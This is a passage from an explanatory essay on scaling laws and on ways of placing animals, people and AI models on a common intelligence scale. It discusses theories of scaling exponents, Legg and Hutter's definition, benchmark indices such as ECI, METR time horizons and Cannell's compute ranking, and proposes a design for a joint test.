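### Where the exponent comes from

A theory that predicted the exponents would give forecasters a reason to trust the curve beyond the range of the data. The simplest ideas come from approximation. *Why Should Intelligence Be Related To Neuron Count?* quotes a friend of the author who compares a network to a curve drawn with straight lines, where a closer match needs more and shorter lines. Mathematicians know how fast the error falls in some simple cases. Hoffmann's team cites an exponent of 1/2 for size in two-layer networks and an upper limit of 1/2 on the exponent for data. The measured exponents are only about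 0.35. If both were 1/2, ten times the compute would remove 44% of the avoidable loss instead of about 30%.

In other theories, the exponent comes from the data. Lavie, Levi and Kahn (2026) explain in *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* that linear regression, a much simpler method whose mathematics is well understood, learns stronger patterns in the data more easily. The same mathematics applies to extremely wide networks whose parameters barely change during training. Practical networks often change how they represent the data as they learn, which can make faint patterns easier to pick up.

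Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, offer a version with a testable prediction. Suppose that predicting text requires many separate skills, and that the k-th most common skill is needed with a frequency proportional to k^−(1+a). A network that has learned only the n most common skills fails whenever a rarer one is needed, and the total of these failures shrinks as n^(−a). If every skill uses the same number of parameters, the avoidable loss falls as N^(−a), so α equals a.

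The same assumptions also predict the data exponent, β. If a network must encounter a skill a certain number of times before learning it, the number of skills it can learn grows as D^(1/(1+a)), and the loss falls as D^(−a/(1+a)). With Hoffmann's α of 0.34, β should be 0.25, reasonably close to the published 0.28. With the refitted α of 0.35, β should be 0.26, but the refitted value is 0.37 with a standard error of 0.02, well above the prediction. The original agreement is therefore no longer evidence for the theory, though the theory might still hold under different assumptions about how networks learn from text they see only once.

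If theories of this kind are broadly right, the exponent depends on the network and on how common and rare patterns are distributed in the training data, so an exponent measured on web text might not hold for laboratory work or for managing a company. None of these theories predicts performance on tasks, so even a successful one would not explain how loss relates to ability.

### Applying the law to brains

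Training many artificial networks under different constraints can at least show which resources substitute for one another. Butkus, Garzón Gupta and Kriegeskorte (2026), in *Growing a Neural Network in Breadth, Depth, and Time*, trained over a thousand small networks to recognise images, with different penalties on width, number of layers and number of processing steps. Each resource could substitute for the others, so a smaller network could match a larger one by running for longer. The networks also tended to spend more time on images that people were slower to recognise, although no human data went into their training.

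If brains make similar trade-offs, neuron count is an incomplete measure of a brain's resources, and a small, fast brain might match a larger, slower one. That would be another possible explanation for how crows do so much with small brains. But the networks had at most six layers and five processing steps, and their main task was sorting tiny pictures into ten categories. The results are evidence that such trade-offs are possible, but they don't provide a scaling exponent for brains.

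Applied directly to a person, the language model law predicts that brain size would hardly matter. Suppose the brain's 10^14 synapses count as parameters and a person could read 3 billion tokens in a lifetime, a hundredth of what GPT-3 trained on. By the refitted equation, ten times the synapses would lower the loss by about 0.004, while ten times the reading would lower it by about 0.4. Yet people with larger brains do somewhat better on tests, and the sibling and genetic studies suggest that at least part of that relation is causal.

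People also learn by seeing, listening and handling things, which the calculation leaves out. This example is also far outside the range of data used to fit the equation. Besiroglu and his co-authors had to exclude five models that the equation fitted badly, all with fewer than 0.4 tokens per parameter, and the person in this example has 0.00003.

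## Measuring animals, people and machines on one scale

Each kind of evidence about scaling has its own unit of ability, such as percentage points for primates finding food under cups, Elo points for programs playing Hex, or loss for language models. There is no conversion between these units. To draw one curve through a macaque, a person and a language model, a researcher needs a measure that can score all three. The distances between scores must also be meaningful, because they determine the shape of the curve.

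### Five systems, three shapes

Suppose five programs differ only in training compute. A tester finds the longest task each can complete, measured by how many minutes a person would need for it, and this length quadruples with every tenfold increase in compute. The tester could report the length in minutes (t), as the number of doublings beyond one minute, or as a percentage, 100·t/(t + 1), which gives numbers like the marks on an easy exam.

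| Compute | Longest task, in minutes | Doublings | Percentage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 50.0 |
| 10 | 4 | 2 | 80.0 |
| 100 | 16 | 4 | 94.1 |
| 1,000 | 64 | 6 | 98.5 |
| 10,000 | 256 | 8 | 99.6 |

Each tenfold increase in compute adds more minutes than the one before, from 3 for the first to 192 for the last. It adds 2 doublings every time, but fewer and fewer percentage points, from 30 at first to about 1 at the end. All three columns rank the programs in the same order, and each can be converted into the others, so further testing of these programs could not show which column is right.

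A particular purpose can justify a choice of spacing. For example, a company that pays people by the hour has a reason to count minutes. There is no agreed purpose for measuring intelligence in general, and each of the measures below spaces scores in its own way.

### Legg and Hutter's definition

Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed a mathematical definition of intelligence in *Universal Intelligence* (2007). Informally, they define it as the ability to achieve goals in many different environments. An agent receives observations and rewards from an environment and responds with actions. The agent could be a program, a person pressing buttons or an animal working for food. In one of their examples, a player guesses how many heads two tossed coins will show, and keeps the coins if the guess is right. With fair coins, the best strategy is to always guess one head. If the coins are biased,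 an intelligent player will notice and adjust.

The formal score of an agent π is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

where μ is an environment, V is the total reward the agent can expect there (at most 1), and K is the length in bits of the shortest program that generates the environment. The sum covers every environment that a computer could simulate. Each extra bit halves an environment's weight, so one with a 10-bit program counts as much as 1,024 with 20-bit programs.

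Nobody can calculate this score exactly. The list of environments is infinite, and finding K means proving that no shorter program generates the same environment. Some shorter programs may run for a very long time before producing anything, and there is no general way to identify the ones that never will. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, describe the measure as only asymptotically computable, meaning that a computer can approach the true value but can't determine how close it has come. A practical version has to sample environments and stop each one after a limited time.

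The weights also depend on the programming language. A maze that takes ten more bits to describe in one language than in another counts for about a thousandth as much in the first. Legg and Hutter justify giving simple environments more weight by Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports judging intelligence by decisions across a wide range of environments but rejects Occam's razor as a justification for the mathematical definition.

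The weights are chosen to add up to no more than 1, and the total reward in each environment is also at most 1, so no agent can score above 1. A rising curve of this score against compute must therefore eventually level off, even if the agent keeps mastering harder environments without limit.

### Animal tests in a virtual arena

*The Animal-AI Environment* (2019) describes a small simulated arena with seven classes of objects and tasks adapted from research on animal cognition. Researchers can use it to test programs on problems like those given to apes and crows.

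In *Direct Human-AI Comparison in the Animal-AI Environment* (2022), Voudouris, Crosby and colleagues gave people and programs the same tests. A later paper, *The Animal-AI Environment* (2023), reports results for 59 children aged 6 to 10 alongside those of trained agents. Each child played four randomly chosen tasks per level, and the children did significantly better than the best systems from a competition held in that environment. Three levels, which covered causal reasoning, memory for hidden objects, and judgements about number and preference, were hard for both the children and the systems.

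These tests need no language or schooling, so they suit a joint scale better than any exam. But the children already knew how walls, ramps and falling objects behave, while the agents had to learn this in training. The agents also date from 2023 or earlier, so the result doesn't show how a current model would do. No animals took part, and a crow's score on a real apparatus, where it can smell the food and feel hungry, isn't directly comparable with a program's score in a simulation.

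The pass rates give a ranking, but equal differences in pass rate may not reflect equal differences in ability. If an agent's pass rate rises from 20% to 40% and a child's from 60% to 80%, their abilities need not have improved by the same amount.

### Rating the questions instead of the test-takers

*General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) introduces 18 scales for rating what a question demands, such as logical reasoning, knowledge of natural science, or understanding other people's minds. Each scale runs from 0 (no demand) to 5 or more. OpenAI's GPT-4o rated 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks, and on a sample of them its ratings agreed well with those of five of the researchers.

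The levels are spaced by how many people can answer questions at each one. By the team's rule of thumb, almost everyone can answer a question at level 1, and each further level has a tenth as many people who can. The team based this rule partly on education statistics, since the levels of knowledge run from elementary school to graduate study.

A model's ability on a scale is the level at which it has a 50% chance of answering correctly, counting only questions where no other demand is higher. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B reached 4.3 for knowledge of natural science. By the rule of thumb, about one person in 2,000 could answer a question at that level. Each model gets a profile of 18 abilities, which doesn't change when new models are released.

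Zhou and colleagues regard these as ratio scales, on which level 6 is twice level 3. By their rule, about one person in 100 can answer a question at level 3 and one in 100,000 at level 6. The level is a logarithm of rarity, but rarity can reasonably be turned into a score in other ways, such as standard deviations (SDs) on a bell curve. Levels 2, 3, 4 and 5 are then 1.3, 2.3, 3.1 and 3.7 SDs above the average person, so the steps shrink from 1.0 to 0.6 SDs. A family of models that gained one level with each tenfold increase in compute would therefore show diminishing returns when measured in SDs.

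The team also trained a program to predict from a question's ratings whether a given model would answer it correctly. Given one question the model got right and one it got wrong, the program gave the first a higher chance of being answered correctly about 84% of the time. This fell to 81% for kinds of task it had not seen in training and 75% for unseen benchmarks. These results are good evidence that the ratings capture real difficulty, but they are not evidence for the spacing between levels. The program is a random forest, which only checks whether a rating is above or below some threshold, so renumbering the levels 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 would leave its predictions unchanged.

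Zhou and colleagues plotted ability against the number of parameters for two families of models. In both, nearly every ability improved much less between the two largest models than between smaller ones. Differences in how much the number of parameters increased from one model to the next don't fully explain this. In the Llama family, overall accuracy rose by about 20 percentage points per tenfold increase in parameters between 11 billion and 90 billion, but by about 6 between 90 billion and 405 billion.

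That looks like levelling off, but neither family isolates the effect of size. The largest Llama model belongs to an earlier release than the others, and the second family consists of distilled models, which learn from the output of a larger one. Few of the questions are hard enough for the best models, either. To estimate abilities near the top, the team added an assumed point of zero success at level 20 to each curve and gave it half of the total weight. Some of the flattening could come from that assumption.

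Animals would be hard to place on these scales because all the questions are text and the levels separate tasks by how many people can do them. Finding food under a cup is easy for nearly all people, so the scales would barely distinguish a mouse from a chimpanzee.

### How the Epoch Capabilities Index links benchmarks

Epoch AI uses 41 benchmarks to give each AI model a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Few models have taken all of them, so the method relies on overlaps between the sets of tests that different models took. Suppose model A took only test 1, model C took only test 2, and model B took both and did much worse on test 2. Test 2 is probably harder, so if A and C each scored 50%, C is probably more capable.

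The formula for a model's expected score on a benchmark is

1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is a slope that describes how sharply the benchmark separates models. Epoch AI estimates all three from the table of scores, then fixes the units by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Two benchmarks, ARC-AGI and WeirdML, both have a difficulty of 145.4, but their slopes are 0.21 and 0.08. Between an ECI of 140 and 150, the expected score rises from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI and only from 39% to 59% on WeirdML.

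On any one benchmark, each ECI point multiplies the odds of success by the same factor. The 20-point gap between the two reference models multiplies the odds by about 5 on WeirdML and 67 on ARC-AGI. As with Elo ratings, a linear rise in ECI means an exponential rise in the odds. This holds only if all benchmarks follow the same S-shaped curve, apart from differences in difficulty and slope. Epoch AI says an ECI value is an abstract number on its own, and publishes curves that convert it into expected benchmark scores.

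A single ECI score per test-taker also cannot capture how people compare with language models. Under the formula, a test-taker with a higher ECI should do better on every benchmark. But most people find the visual puzzles in ARC-AGI fairly easy and do little better than guessing on graduate-level science questions, while for several years language models showed the opposite pattern.

### METR's time horizon

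METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures a model's ability by the length of the tasks it can complete. It times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and fits an S-shaped curve to the model's success rate against the logarithm of those times. The time horizon is the task length at which the curve gives a 50% success rate. *Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, January 2026) reported time horizons of 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 and 214 minutes for GPT-5. A correction in March later lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%.

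Time has a true zero, so "twice as long" is meaningful, though it needn't mean "twice as able". The risk of a mistake builds up over a long task, as it does over a long proof, so a model that makes fatal mistakes half as often has a horizon twice as long.

METR's current tasks are also too short to measure the most capable models reliably. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR (May 2026) considers time horizons above 16 hours unreliable with these tasks, and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was already at 16 hours or more. For models beyond that point, the horizon gives only a lower bound. Longer tasks could raise the limit, but they would require paying skilled people to spend days or weeks on each one.

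### Dates instead of compute

Researchers usually plot both ECI and time horizons against models' release dates rather than compute. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* gives GPT-4 an ECI of 125.8, so ECI rose by 24 points between GPT-4 and GPT-5. Over the same period, METR's time horizon became 61 times as long. On linear axes, ECI appears to rise steadily while the time horizon accelerates sharply. The two graphs look much more alike when time horizons are plotted on a logarithmic axis, because 61-fold growth is about six doublings, or one for every four ECI points.

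Epoch AI calculates ECI without using dates or compute. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* still found a linear rise over time, so the trend isn't an artefact of including dates in the calculation. But the trend can't isolate the effect of computing power, because a release date doesn't measure the resources used to build a model, and released models don't form a controlled series in which only those resources vary.

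The estimated gain from more compute depends heavily on how compute is measured. A data insight from Epoch AI (September 2026) put the index's recent rise at 14 points a year. If training compute grows 3.6-fold a year, that is 25 points for each tenfold increase. If effective compute grows 10.7-fold a year, it is about 14. The larger figure attributes all the gains from better algorithms to compute, while the smaller one relies on effective compute, which is difficult to measure.

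Plotting the index against actual training compute would be better, but compute data is scarce for closed models, especially recent ones, according to a reply in the discussion of Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index*.

### One model, two scores

Even for a single model on a single test, the vertical position can be ambiguous. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of interactive environments, all of which people can solve. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, September 2026) reports two results from the same day. Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness, the software that connects a model to the test, and 99.9% with another harness that uses features designed by OpenAI to manage what the model keeps in view.

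The model had the same parameters and training compute both times. If its two scores were plotted against either resource, they would lie on one vertical line, 37 points apart. ARC Prize uses the lower score for comparisons with other developers' models, because they all use the same harness. Someone who wants to know what the complete product can do has a reason to prefer the higher score. A scaling curve needs one rule for every point, because changing the harness partway through would produce a jump unrelated to scale.

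People pose a similar problem, because a person with a notebook can solve problems that the same person can't solve without one.

### Standard deviations as a common unit

Researchers can express a model's gains on tests designed for people in standard deviations (SD) of human performance. Redwood Research did this for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 using American exams for students. GPT-4 was ahead by 0.5 SD on the SAT, 1.0 and 1.4 on two parts of the GRE, 1.2 on the LSAT and 1.9 on AP calculus, an average of 1.2 SD. Redwood estimates that GPT-4 had 10 to 30 times the effective compute of GPT-3.5, which gives a gain of 0.8 to 1.2 SD per tenfold increase. The choice of exam affects this result more than the uncertainty in compute does, because the largest gain is almost four times the smallest.

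The figure is similar for OpenAI's o1-preview, o1 and o3. Each model scored about 1 SD higher than the one before on programming and mathematics contests, and Redwood thinks each had roughly ten times as much reinforcement learning as its predecessor.

The Go program AlphaGo Zero seems to have improved much faster. After 15 hours of training, its Elo rating was 2,400, around the level of the thousandth-best human player. After 40 hours, it was 4,000, somewhat above the best human player. Redwood counts this as perhaps 1.9 SD for 2.7 times the compute, or about 4.5 SD per tenfold increase. It lowers the estimate to between 2 and 4 SD because progress within a single training run can look misleadingly fast. It suggests about 1 SD per tenfold increase if the program can't search while playing.

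The Elo ratings suggest that even the lower estimate may be too high. A gain of 1,600 points for 2.7 times the compute is about 3,800 points per tenfold increase, but controlled studies of Hex, Connect Four and Pentago found gains of only 220 to 500 points per tenfold increase. At 500, gaining 1,600 points would take more than 1,000 times the compute, and the gain would be only 0.6 SD per tenfold increase. Ratings from different games are not strictly comparable, but a gap this large suggests that the middle of one training run is a poor guide to the gains from more compute.

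| Evidence | What grows tenfold | Whose SD | Gain in SDs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on exams | Effective compute | People who take the exam | About 1 |
| o1-preview, o1 and o3 | Reinforcement learning | Contest entrants | About 1 |
| AlphaGo Zero | Compute within one run | Go players | 2–4 |
| Human brains | Brain volume, converted to compute | General population | 2–6 |

Part of the difference between the exams and the brains comes from the horizontal axis. If a larger brain is treated as a larger network trained on more data, the figure falls from 6 SD to 3 SD. Brain volume may also partly reflect good health, and a network's size has no similar link to its quality.

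The unit also changes from row to row. People who take the LSAT vary less in the skills it tests than the general population does, so an SD among them is a smaller difference in skill. Converting the exam gains to general-population SDs would shrink them and widen the gap with brain volume.

In Go, the range of human skill may cover only a small part of what is possible. Redwood argues that the best program anyone could build today would easily beat the best player from a billion Earths. A program that improves steadily on Go's full scale would then cross many human standard deviations in a short time, while the same rate of improvement would cross few on an exam where people differ greatly.

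These figures are therefore not independent estimates of one slope, so averaging them would make little sense. The exam figure is the most relevant to forecasters because it concerns general-purpose models and effective compute, but it is based on two models whose training differed in many ways.

SDs also become harder to interpret above the human range. Redwood considered using ranks instead, with each tenfold increase in effective compute improving a model's rank in a profession by a factor of 20. In a profession of 2 million people, going from the median to 1 SD above it improves a person's rank about threefold, from 1,000,000th to 300,000th. Going from 3 to 4 SD improves it about 43-fold, from 2,700th to 63rd. Steady progress in SDs therefore means accelerating progress in rank. Beyond the level of the best person, which Redwood guesses is 7 to 9 SD above the median, no data can show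 which scale is better.

### Cannell's ranking of brains and networks

In 2022 Jacob Cannell, a writer on AI and neuroscience, made the most direct attempt to put brains and machines on one curve. For each system he estimated the total compute used in learning, or the computation per step times the number of steps. For example, a honey bee's brain has about 10^9 synapses and matures in about 10^6 seconds. He assumed each synapse could operate 100 times a second, which gives a total of 10^17 operations. He proposed that the intelligence of the best systems is proportional to this total.

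His list has six whole brains, two parts of brains and nine artificial networks. These are some of the entries.

| System | Total learning compute |
|---|---|
| Roundworm | 10^11 |
| DQN, which plays Atari games | 4×10^15 |
| Honey bee | 10^17 |
| Cat | 2×10^21 |
| Raven | 2×10^22 |
| VPT, which plays Minecraft | 5×10^22 |
| GPT-3 | 3×10^23 |
| Human | 10^25 |

Cannell imagined a committee of experts ranking such systems by intelligence, but he made the judgements himself, knowing the theory they were meant to test. He called the order of the whole brains "rather obvious". He placed VPT near a cat, or between a cat and a raven, and guessed that most people would place DQN near a honey bee or a lizard. He left many pairs unranked because the two systems, such as a speech recogniser and a Go program, have no tasks in common.

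Even his own judgements don't match the ranking by compute. VPT used 25 times the cat's total compute, and DQN used a twenty-fifth of the honey bee's. Errors of that size still leave a clear trend over a range of 14 orders of magnitude, and it would be surprising if a roundworm's total had turned out larger than a person's. But the list isn't precise enough to forecast what ten times the compute would add.

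A ranking also can't show that the relationship is proportional, because any rising curve would produce the same order. If intelligence were proportional to training compute, GPT-4 would have been about twice as intelligent as a person in 2023, since outside estimates put its training at about 2×10^25 FLOP. This doesn't refute Cannell's theory, because he allowed for roughly a tenfold uncertainty in the human figure and treated compute as a limit on ability, not a guarantee of it. But with those allowances, the theory predicts little about any system whose compute is within a factor of ten of the brain's.

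His total also combines brain size with learning time. Larger-brained animals tend to take longer to mature, so the list can't separate the effect of a bigger brain from that of more time to learn.

### What a joint test would need

Animals, people and programs would have to attempt the same problems, without language, for rewards they seek. Since a crow can't easily use a simulation and many programs have no body, researchers would need a physical and a virtual version of each task. People could try both, and if they found one much harder, researchers could correct for the difference or drop the task, though the correction might not hold for crows.

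The tasks should also have roughly the same order of difficulty for every group. If detours are easier than counting for crows and the reverse is true for programs, one number can't describe both, and the researchers should draw a separate curve for each ability. The tasks also need to cover a wide range of difficulty. Ravens and chimpanzees both scored 100% on the cylinder task, so a joint test needs some problems that neither they nor the best programs can always solve, and others that are easy enough for a guppy to solve.

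Researchers would have to set the spacing between points on the scale before seeing any results, and base it on something other than the scores. One candidate is the amount of search a problem requires, as in Hernández-Orallo's proposed scale. Researchers should then redraw the curve with at least one other defensible spacing. If it bends with one spacing but not the other, the test has established a ranking but not the shape of the curve.

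Each design should appear at several sizes, with training and experience held as constant as possible. Comparing sizes within a design gives a slope, the gain in intelligence per tenfold increase in computing power, that avoids part of the uncertainty about the brain's computing speed. If every brain does the same unknown amount of computation per synapse, an error in estimating that amount shifts the whole curve left or right on a logarithmic axis without changing the slope. The slope will be wrong if larger brains do more or less computation per synapse than smaller ones.

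For programs, the rules should specify the harness, the number of attempts and the compute allowed per answer. People and animals need matching rules about practice, time and tools. The researchers should publish predictions for the largest systems before testing them, and anyone judging a performance should not know the size of the brain or network that produced it.
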